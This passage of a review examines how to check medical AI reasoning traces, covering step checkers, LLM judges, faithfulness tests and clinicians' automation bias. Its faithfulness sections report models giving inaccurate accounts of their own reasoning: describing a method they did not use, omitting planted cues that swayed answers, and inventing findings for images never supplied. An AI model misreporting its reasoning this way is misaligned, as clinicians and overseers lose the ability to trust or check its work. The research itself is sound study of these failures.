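The checker caught 81% of errors in the expert-written traces and 69% in the model-written ones. If it had merely learned to recognise text that a model had tampered with, it should have done best on the model-written traces, so that worry was mostly unfounded. The lower figure is probably more relevant to a hospital that wants to check an AI system's reasoning, although the two groups of traces also came from different sets of questions.

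The labels may favour model checkers. When a physician corrected the reasoning or the error labels, the correction stood only if at least two of three language models supported it. Otherwise, the whole question was left out, and 1,600 of about 15,000 questions were lost this way. Some of the rejected corrections may have been mistaken or too strict. In other cases, the physician may have been right and the models may have shared a blind spot, and those cases matter most for testing model checkers. Two of the voting models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, were also tested as checkers.

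Physician review still seems to have been worth the effort. Without it, the trained model's error recall fell from 77% to 70%, and the share of correct traces it wrongly flagged rose from 2.1% to 5.6%. Part of the benefit may come from the model learning the reviewers' conventions, because the test labels went through the same review.

### When wrong steps are rare

About a third of the steps in MedPRMBench's corrupted traces are wrong. A good diagnostic model would make far fewer mistakes, so a smaller share of the flagged steps would be wrong. The table shows how the same checker, with 75% error recall and a 5% false alarm rate, would perform on 1,000 steps at three error rates.

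| Wrong steps | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 (33%) | 250 | 33 | 88% |
| 220 (22%, as in the MedThinkVQA sample) | 165 | 39 | 81% |
| 20 (2%) | 15 | 49 | 23% |

When 2% of steps are wrong, more than three in four flags are false alarms, even though the checker is no worse than before. It wrongly flags 5% of the 980 correct steps, or 49, and catches 75% of the 20 wrong ones, or 15. Its PRMScore would fall from about 86% to 66%. At GPT-5.4's false alarm rate of 25.7%, only about 6% of flags would be right.

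The 23% could be too low for a checker like the trained 8B model. Its 4.8% false alarm rate comes from traces with planted errors, where a correct step may be next to a wrong one or build on it. It raised a false alarm in only 2% of the traces without errors, or between about 0.2% and 2% of their steps. If those step rates applied to most correct steps, roughly 43% to 86% of its flags would be right. However, those traces were similar to the ones it had trained on, and a hospital's traces might not be.

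A checker is also harder to test when errors are rare. At a 2% error rate, physicians would have to read about 2,200 steps to find 44 wrong ones. Reading only the flagged steps would be much quicker but would miss every error the checker passed. A hospital could supplement a random sample by planting the errors it fears most, for example by changing the dates of blood tests in traces that physicians have already approved.

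### How model checkers compare with physicians

On MedThinkVQA, where the errors were natural, GPT-5 agreed with one physician at a kappa of 0.84 and with the other at 0.70. The physicians agreed with each other at 0.82, so GPT-5 agreed with the first physician about as well as the second physician did.

Even with a kappa of 0.70, GPT-5 could miss many errors. Suppose GPT-5 and the second physician each marked 44 of the 202 steps as wrong. They would then disagree on about 20 steps, and GPT-5 would have missed about 10 of the 44 errors the physician marked, or nearly a quarter. GPT-5 also had the experts' text, which wouldn't exist for a new patient.

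Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, in September 2026. They collected 9,217 scores from seven published studies, in which 11 physicians had graded answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models, and then had language models grade the answers with the same rubrics. Both sets of scores apply to whole written answers, so they are only indirect evidence about checking single steps.

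The table shows how often physicians agreed with each other on five tasks, and how often the best of three leading models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) agreed with physicians.

| Task | Physicians with each other | Best model with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Published case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| NEJM Healer teaching cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
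| Real emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Decisions about treatment and care | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The best model matched the physicians on three of the five tasks, but no single model did so on all of them, and choosing the wrong one could sharply reduce agreement with physicians. On the landmark cases, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, compared with only about 30% for GPT-5 and Claude.

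The models' average scores for the same answers also differed by up to 17 points. On the landmark cases, Gemini gave an average of 74%, the same as the physicians, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. Adjusting one model's marks for strictness wouldn't fix this, because how strict a model was compared with the others depended on the cases. Claude was the harshest of the three on the published case conferences, where it gave 71% and physicians gave 88%, but the most generous on the emergency cases. If two companies used different judges to score their products' reasoning, a 17-point gap between the products could come entirely from the judges.

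Buckley and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to score cases more like physicians do, using physicians' scores for only 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 points, reaching 92% on the case conferences and 61% on the landmark cases. Putting a few scored examples in the prompt didn't help consistently. The trained judge, PrecepTron, runs on a single 80GB graphics processor, so a hospital could use it without sending records to an outside company.

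But a judge trained to agree with physicians can also pick up their leniency, and its scores will reflect any weakness in the rubric. When GPT-5 was given at most 50 tokens (about 40 words) of each landmark case, PrecepTron still gave its answers at least 80% of the available marks. Buckley and colleagues suggest that such rubrics may reward good guesses. For S4, the laboratory record is a better test of the checker than agreement with physicians.

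### Checking image steps without the image

A checker also needs the relevant evidence. When Jung and colleagues used the text-only Med-PRM as the judge in MRPO, the model they trained became less accurate. Accuracy fell most on questions about pathology images, from 21.5% to 13.4%. With judges that accept images, the same model improved, reaching an average accuracy of 29.1% with GPT-5-mini and about 28% with either of two open models.

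Jung and colleagues conclude that Med-PRM "cannot properly assess visual reasoning" without the image. This is true in principle, because a checker without the X-ray can assess whether a blunted costophrenic angle is plausible in a given patient, but not whether the angle is blunted.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the missing image, though. GPT-5-mini also received the correct answer and the reference reasoning, and Med-PRM is a small model that flagged most correct steps even on MedPRMBench's text-only questions. A cleaner test would run the same checker on the same steps with and without the image, and report its error recall and false alarm rate for image steps separately.

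## Testing whether the stated steps produced the answer

Even a perfect checker can pass a trace that misreports how the model reached its answer. In the running case, the model could take "heart failure" from an old diagnosis in the record, then write six true steps that support it. The answer is right for this patient, but the next patient's old diagnosis may be wrong, and the model could repeat it with steps that look just as convincing.

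*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. Researchers who examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised sum for "near 36 plus near 60". When they asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding digits and carrying the one, which is a correct method but not the one it had used.

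Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful only if its steps affect the conclusion, the conclusion doesn't rest on something else, and the trace includes every important influence. They also ask for sound reasoning, though they acknowledge that a model can itself reason badly. They used GPT-4o to classify papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved written reasoning. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, a method or safety claim depended on the trace showing how the model reached its answer.

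Researchers have three main ways to test this.

| Test | In the running case | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or swap the image | Send the record without the X-ray, or with another patient's normal X-ray | The model still writes S1 and S2 |
| Edit a step | Change "right" to "left" in S2 and have the model answer from there | An answer that depends on the side stays the same |
| Add a misleading cue | Add "the referring doctor suspects pneumonia" to the record | The answer becomes pneumonia, and the trace doesn't mention the note |

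### Removing the image

In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues reported in *Mirage* that they had sent 200 questions about images, without the images, to versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, among others. The questions came from 20 categories. On average, every model confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described the missing image 90% to 100% of the time.

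When asked to interpret a chest X-ray it had not received, GPT-5 reported a normal-sized heart, no consolidation and no pleural effusion. S3 could therefore appear in a trace even if the X-ray had failed to upload.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. The model invented a disease more often than it reported a normal result or refused, and the diseases included heart attacks and melanoma. They told the model that there was one attachment, which would mislead a person too, but a hospital's software could send the same message when an upload fails.

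Asadi and colleagues then measured how much accuracy models kept without images. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on three medical benchmarks (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three general ones (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. They report that for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding images. On MedXpertQA-MM, for example, GPT-5.1 got 44% right without images and 65.5% with them, a gain of about 22 points.

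"Every" may be slightly too strong. Elsewhere in the paper, Gemini 3 Pro answers 758 of the 2,000 MedXpertQA-MM questions correctly without images (38%) and 77.8% with them, so images added about 40 points, slightly more than the model scored without them. Its MicroVQA figures show the same pattern. The comparison is also easy to satisfy on yes-or-no questions like those from VQA-RAD, because guessing gives 50% and images can add at most 50 points. The MedXpertQA-MM result is stronger evidence, since guessing among its five options would give only 20%.

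Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from the ReXVQA benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions from the benchmark, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. The model had probably learned patterns in how the questions were written, which would be of little use with a real patient.

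None of this means that models ignore images, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim so. After they removed every MedXpertQA-MM question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, Gemini 3 Pro still answered 52.3% of the remaining questions correctly when given the images.

Invented descriptions of an image can sound convincing, so checking a trace against a checklist of what the image shows catches them more easily than reading the trace alone. When Baghbanzadeh and colleagues replaced the images in their benchmark with blank ones, five models lost about a quarter of their accuracy but 30% to 51% of their reasoning scores. The scores for describing the image and connecting it to the answer fell most. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) applies the removal test directly to traces, using a measure that detects claims the model still makes without the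 image.

### Swapping the image or erasing a finding

A model may handle a missing image differently from an ordinary X-ray because a missing image is an unusual input. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) instead swapped in another patient's X-ray. For the running case, they would ask whether there is fluid around the lung, then replace the original with an X-ray that also shows fluid and, separately, with one that doesn't. A model that uses the image should change its answer only for the X-ray without fluid.

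Three of the five vision-language models tested changed 48% to 54% of their correct answers when the X-ray was replaced with one that had the opposite label, compared with 22% to 26% when the new X-ray had the same label. So they kept about half of their answers even though the opposite-label image should have made them wrong. Some of the labels came from radiologists' reports and may be wrong, which would make the models look worse than they are. Of the other two models, Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about equally often after either swap, and LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question.

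But swapping in another patient's X-ray can change many findings at once, and testing one finding requires changing only that finding. For S2, an editing program could repaint the blunted corner to look sharp. It would also make a control image, with the corner unchanged and a patch of the same shape repainted elsewhere. If the model stops reporting the blunted angle in both images, it is reacting to signs of editing. If it still reports the blunted angle in both, its answer doesn't depend on the corner.

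In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) ran this test in November on nine commercial models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A program erased the finding from 219 images, and the models still reported it in 41% to 62% of them. The models were right on 83% to 89% of the images where the finding remained, so ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem.

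Part of this happened because the program didn't always erase the finding. Two specialists looked at 36 of the erased images without knowing which images had been edited, and still saw the finding in 16. But on the 20 images they accepted as free of the finding, the nine models reported it 43% of the time. The models may have relied on the surrounding tissue or on what usually appears in such images. The specialist results are interim, and the test scored only answers, so it doesn't show what the models would have written in a trace.

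When the image was plain grey, all nine models asked for a better one and none reported a finding. The instructions explicitly offered that option, and a grey image is not the same as no image, so the apparent progress since *Mirage* may not be real.

### Editing a step

These image tests show whether the image influenced the model. Testing whether the written steps influenced the answer requires changing the steps while keeping the image the same. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position, Not Provenance* with a method called CoT-Mediate, using questions about radiology images from VQA-RAD.

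1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. GPT-4o-mini changes one clinical detail in the reasoning: the side of the body, whether a finding is present, its severity, size, location or density, or the diagnosis.
3. GPT-4o-mini also records the answer that the edited reasoning implies. The test counts only edits that imply a different answer from the original.
4. The model answers again with the edited reasoning in front of it.

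The third step matters for the running case. If someone changes "right" to "left" in S2, the remaining findings still suggest heart failure, so an unchanged diagnosis doesn't show whether the model used S2. The edit is a useful test if the question is "Is there fluid around the right lung?", because it changes the implied answer from yes to no.

A model might follow the edited text only because it tends to believe whatever text it receives. To separate this from use of its own reasoning, Bhowal and colleagues delivered each edit in two ways. In one, the text appeared in the prompt after the word "Evidence". In the other, they inserted it where the model's own reasoning would be, as if the model had just written it, and let the model produce only the answer. They tested two small medical models, with these results for questions with fixed answers, nearly all of them yes or no:

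| How often the answer followed the edit | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Placed in the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Own reasoning, presence or absence of a finding | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Own reasoning, left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording the reasoning without changing any clinical detail altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the content. Both models followed edits to their own reasoning more often than edits presented as evidence, though the difference was small for MedGemma.

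Bhowal and colleagues measured deference in two further ways. First, they removed the evidence prompt's instruction to rely only on the supplied text. MedGemma then changed its answer 9 percentage points less often, while LLaVA-Med showed no clear change. Second, they kept the text identical and changed only its label. MedGemma changed its answer slightly more often for "a senior radiologist's note" than for "a medical student's note" (46.1% against 42.5%). LLaVA-Med showed no clear difference between those two labels, but it adopted text labelled "your own earlier finding" only 16% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the same kind of text placed where its own reasoning would be.

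The results for left and right come from only 29 questions for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma, but they are worrying because confusing the two sides can lead to treatment on the wrong one. If S2 changed from "right" to "left", LLaVA-Med would usually still give its original answer about the right lung. Ignoring the edit isn't always bad, because the edited step is often false. A model that goes back to the image and rejects the step may give the patient a better answer, though its stated steps would then be a worse guide to that answer. The models probably rejected some edits this way, because both changed their answers more often when the researchers replaced the image with a grey one.

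High scores on this test can also mislead, because the model may be copying a conclusion from its stated reasoning instead of reasoning from evidence. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 11 words. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the reasoning is "the heart appears enlarged", changing that sentence almost determines the answer.

*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) shows how much copying a stated answer could affect such a test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 50 questions about photographs with recoloured objects and, when given misleading cues, got 3 right. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with reasoning it had written without the cues, it got 30 right. It got 38 right when they supplied only the answer it had given without the cues, and 1 when they supplied the reasoning without the answer. A medical version of this control would help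 show whether CoT-Mediate measures more than copying.

The image tests and the editing test can also give opposite results for similar models. LLaVA-Med mostly followed its written reasoning in Bhowal and colleagues' study, but it ignored the X-rays in Lotfinia and colleagues' study. The questions and setups differed, but in principle a model can base its answer on its written steps without basing those steps on the image.

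### Adding a misleading cue

In the third test, the tester plants an influence and checks whether it appears in the trace. In the running case, the tester adds a note to the record saying that the referring doctor suspects pneumonia. If the answer changes from heart failure to pneumonia, the note probably caused the change, and the tester looks for it in the trace. In a study of this kind cited by Barez and colleagues, two models that are now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged a planted answer only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively.

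Text cues can change answers about chest X-rays. *MC-CXR* (2026) tested ten models and found that misleading text moved them from correct answers towards the suggested one, while misleading images scattered their answers. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) also found that text could override what the X-ray showed. *MC-CXR* asked for answers without reasoning, so it can't show whether a trace would have revealed the cue.

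Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested this on non-medical images, and their results suggest that counting mentions can mislead. In their main comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to name the colour of a shape in 50 scenes where it had answered correctly without cues. Marks on the image pointed to a wrong answer, and in the second condition a written hint pointed to the same wrong answer.

| Cues | Chose the suggested wrong answer | Did so without mentioning any cue |
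|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks and written hint | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

The second condition looks much better if only unmentioned cues are counted, but the model made more mistakes in it. Most of the improvement came from mentions of the text. Only eight of the 49 wrong answers in the second condition came with an explanation that mentioned the marks on the image. In a hospital, a trace could likewise mention the referring doctor's note but leave out an arrow drawn on the X-ray.

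Asking the model to disclose more didn't reliably help. When the prompt told it to list the visual evidence and any cues first, unmentioned errors on 40 of these scenes fell from six to none, but the model still chose the wrong answer in 39. The pattern varied across models and tasks, and the four models in the main tests were small. In limited tests of commercial models, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues in 19 of 22 questions on one task and never mentioned them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 questions on another task and mentioned them every time.

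Zaman and Srivastava (2025) point out in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace can omit a cue and still be faithful. Suppose a doctor's note makes the model look for pneumonia, and the model writes "there is a faint patch in the right lung" and concludes pneumonia. The trace is incomplete because it omits the note, but the stated patch did lead to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava found that unmentioned hints can affect the answer through the written reasoning in this way. In some settings, letting the models generate more text raised the share of traces that mentioned the hint to as much as 90%.

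### What the tests leave open

A cue test covers only the planted cue. A model that always mentions the referring doctor's suspicion may still omit an old diagnosis, the patient's age or the style of the hospital's X-rays when these influence its answer. Barez and colleagues also warn that a high rate of mentions doesn't show that the other steps in the trace affected the answer.

Editing one step at a time can fail to reveal that step's influence when other steps support the same conclusion. If someone deletes S1, the fluid and the BNP result still suggest heart failure, and deleting only S2 or only S4 may also leave steps that suggest it. Each step would then look unimportant even if the model needed at least one of them. A changed answer can also mislead, because the edited trace may be so unlike anything the model would write that the model behaves unpredictably.

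Results from many cases also can't show whether a particular trace produced its answer. If a model follows its own reasoning 73.5% of the time, a doctor can't tell whether today's diagnosis is one of those cases. A hospital could run the test on that patient's case, but inserting text into a model's reasoning requires access that commercial products may not provide. Researchers can instead look for the cause inside the model, though Barez and colleagues say the most detailed methods are hard to scale to large models.

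### Whether a physician needs a faithful trace

A doctor may not need to know how the model reached its answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that for a single decision, it matters more whether an explanation helps a person check the answer. In the paper's example, an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall, regardless of how the AI found it.

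Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed such a check. In all five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed this benefit, and they included the only clearly medical experiment, which was about treating sepsis. The pattern is striking, but the split may look a little cleaner than it is because Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves.

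Their argument works well for S4. A doctor who opens the laboratory record will see that the BNP result is two years old, whether or not the model used it. It also works for S1, because the doctor can measure the heart. In both cases, checking the claim takes much less work than making the diagnosis again.

Checking the steps works less well for the diagnosis itself. An enlarged heart and a blunted angle don't prove heart failure the way a valid path proves that a maze has an exit. Fok and Weld discuss a harder maze with three exits, in which the AI has to name the nearest one. They expect that a path to that exit wouldn't help much, because the person also needs to see the paths to the other two. Similarly, a doctor considering heart failure also needs the evidence for pneumonia and for a blood clot in the lung. A model that starts from an old diagnosis and looks for support could list only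 true findings and omit any that point elsewhere, so the doctor could confirm every step and still be misled.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that most safety analyses may not need a trace to be faithful in every situation. It treats the trace as a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning. If a model can't do a task without writing out the intermediate steps, those steps probably affect the result. This may apply to a long dose calculation, but a model can probably name heart failure as a likely cause of breathlessness without writing anything down.

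Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict how the model will behave with other patients. Fok and Weld agree that faithful explanations can help people find faults in a model and judge whether it will work on new cases. Checking the six steps of the invented trace can't show whether the model relies on old diagnoses. A hospital could test this by replacing the old diagnosis of "heart failure" with a different one in copies of test records and seeing whether the answer changes with it.

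## How clinicians act on AI reasoning they are shown

Fok and Weld's argument depends on the doctor checking the explanation. A busy doctor may find the BNP of 900 in S4 plausible and read on without opening the laboratory record. Researchers study what clinicians do by giving them AI advice that is sometimes wrong and recording how often they follow it.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, and it can be strong even when the machine gives no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and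 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Radiologists may also look less carefully when an AI reports nothing. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed a cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the typical reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking also recorded fewer and shorter looks in those cases. In the running case, S3 ("no consolidation") could have the same effect on a doctor who hasn't yet examined the lungs.

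### Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested whether a language model's written reasoning helps radiologists make correct diagnoses. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. The cases came from the same *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz that Jin and colleagues used, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis instead of choosing one. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images.

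The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. One group had no AI, and the other three saw advice from GPT-4, including its mistakes. Each of the three saw a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The paper's abstract writes this percentage-point difference as "12.2%". The single diagnosis raised accuracy by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

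After the researchers adjusted for decision time and for the length of the advice and answers, the gain from step-by-step reasoning shrank to 4.6 points, and the list group did 4.8 points worse than the group without AI. The 4.6-point figure could be too low if reasoning helps partly by making radiologists take longer over a case, because adjusting for time would then remove some of the real benefit.

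The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's. For the list, it counts only matches with the first diagnosis.

| GPT-4's advice | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
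| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when it came as a list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list can look complete, so radiologists stop considering other diagnoses.

They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Only four diagnoses in the step-by-step format were wrong, so this comparison is imprecise.

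The second row is the most relevant to S4, because it covers right diagnoses with faulty explanations. When shown step-by-step reasoning, radiologists agreed with these diagnoses slightly more often than when the explanation was sound. Some may have noticed the fault and agreed anyway, since the diagnosis was right, but the experiment recorded only their diagnoses. A doctor could similarly agree that the invented patient has heart failure without learning that the BNP test needs repeating.

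Some of the benefit of showing step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis on its list. Step-by-step reasoning still did best after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage over the other two. Clinicians' accuracy was 94% with the reasoning, 96% with the list, 90% with the single diagnosis and 78% without AI. This comparison excludes the cases in which the format affected whether the advice was right, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

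### Doctors and lay people diagnosing skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes separate experiments with lay people and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 under a different title, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether the skin mark was a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier gave them the right answer for ten photographs and the wrong one for two. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see only the classifier's prediction and confidence, or to see one of three kinds of explanation as well. A heatmap highlighted the areas that contributed to the prediction, a second method displayed similar images, and in the third GPT-4V explained the prediction in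 words. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations increased both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice. The explanations rarely described signs that weren't there. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V could cite the mole's uneven shape, a real feature, as evidence of cancer. A step checker might pass most of an explanation like this even though the explanation would mislead the reader.

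The second experiment involved 153 primary care physicians, who typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 points. Written explanations appeared to help least, raising accuracy by 17.7 points compared with about 26 for the prediction alone, though the difference wasn't significant. But the explanations made the physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI).

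Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, and MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that incorrect advice did not mislead the clinicians.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the physicians' accuracy started at about 11.5% and had little room to fall. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI would also show no change in accuracy, despite having followed bad advice.

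An older experiment, in which accuracy had more room to fall, had a different result. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing advice from a fictitious AI. Their initial accuracy on everyday cases was 74%. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and correct treatment plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points.

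The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study were also less resilient when they got the advice before making their own diagnosis. The proportion of physicians who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points with written explanations, more than with any other kind.

### Heatmaps and boxes

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had more encouraging results with heatmaps in a *European Radiology* study, which AuntMinnieEurope described in *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first without AI, then with its advice, then with its advice and a heatmap. The researchers changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category on the usual scale of suspicion, without telling the radiologists.

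Heatmaps about halved how often the altered advice swayed the radiologists. When the advice came before their own reading, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. When it came afterwards, it led them to change a correct rating in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them.

The true effect may be smaller. The researchers' adjusted analysis gives an odds ratio of 0.56 for advice shown first, which would lower 36.1% to about 24% rather than 17.8%. The heatmap reading also came last, after the radiologists had seen every mammogram twice.

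The way the researchers created the errors may matter more. They changed the AI's rating, but the heatmap presumably reflected its original reading, so the two might not have matched. When they raised the rating, a radiologist could notice that the heatmap highlighted nothing suspicious. When a real model misreads an image, its heatmap comes from the same misreading and may fit the wrong advice well.

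In an earlier trial with a biased model, heatmaps helped much less. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the trial, which appeared in *JAMA* in 2023. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read cases much like the running one, with a chest X-ray, symptoms and laboratory results. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was causing the patient's breathing failure.

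Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. These are the changes from that level, in percentage points:

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model. The confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may not have helped at all. In one example, the model had learned to predict age, but its output was labeled as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmap highlighted the patient's bones instead of the lungs, yet some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient didn't have.

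In a randomised experiment from 2024, 220 US physicians each read eight chest X-rays and then saw advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Of the physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. The experiment compared *local* explanations, which were boxes drawn on the patient's own X-ray, with *global* explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested condition beside the patient's.

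When the advice was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical examples. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with examples, and this difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The researchers also measured "simple trust", meaning how quickly physicians agreed or disagreed with the advice. Physicians agreed faster with boxes than with examples, whether the advice was right or wrong, although they didn't rate boxes as significantly more useful. No group worked without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

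### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured success differently. Pesapane and colleagues counted how often radiologists followed wrong advice, while Xu and colleagues mainly measured accuracy, which can hide the effect of wrong advice when few answers were right to begin with. Averaging over all cases can hide it too. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, most of GPT-4's diagnoses were right, so a format that encouraged agreement could raise overall accuracy without helping anyone catch an error.

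Expertise explains some of the remaining variation in how clinicians respond to AI. In a 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading advice nearly halved early-stage radiology residents' accuracy on cancers, while the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation stayed about the same. When wrong advice was shown first in the heatmap study, the least experienced radiologists followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%, though each group had only two people. Expertise could also help explain why heatmaps worked better for breast radiologists than for the general hospital clinicians in the Michigan trial.

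The type of explanation also matters, mainly because some are easier to check than others. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A breast radiologist can compare a heatmap with the mammogram in seconds. A lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border may see the border but not know how often harmless moles have one.

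Explanations may help when they expose a conflict the reader can recognise, and do harm when they make a wrong answer sound well supported. This seems the best reading of the results, but none of the experiments tested it directly. In the running case, two lines drawn across the X-ray could expose a bad measurement in S1. But the written trace makes S4 more convincing without showing the doctor that the date is wrong.

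Time pressure probably doesn't explain the differences, because Spitzer and colleagues set no upper time limit and the chest X-ray experiment didn't reproduce the pressures of real practice. Pesapane and colleagues suggest that hurried radiologists may rely on mental shortcuts, so doctors on a busy ward could catch fewer errors than these volunteers did.

### Showing doctors which advice to doubt

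Clinicians could in principle use a checker's verdicts to focus on the steps most likely to be wrong. But none of the experiments above showed them a score or warning for each step, and no published trial seems to have done so.

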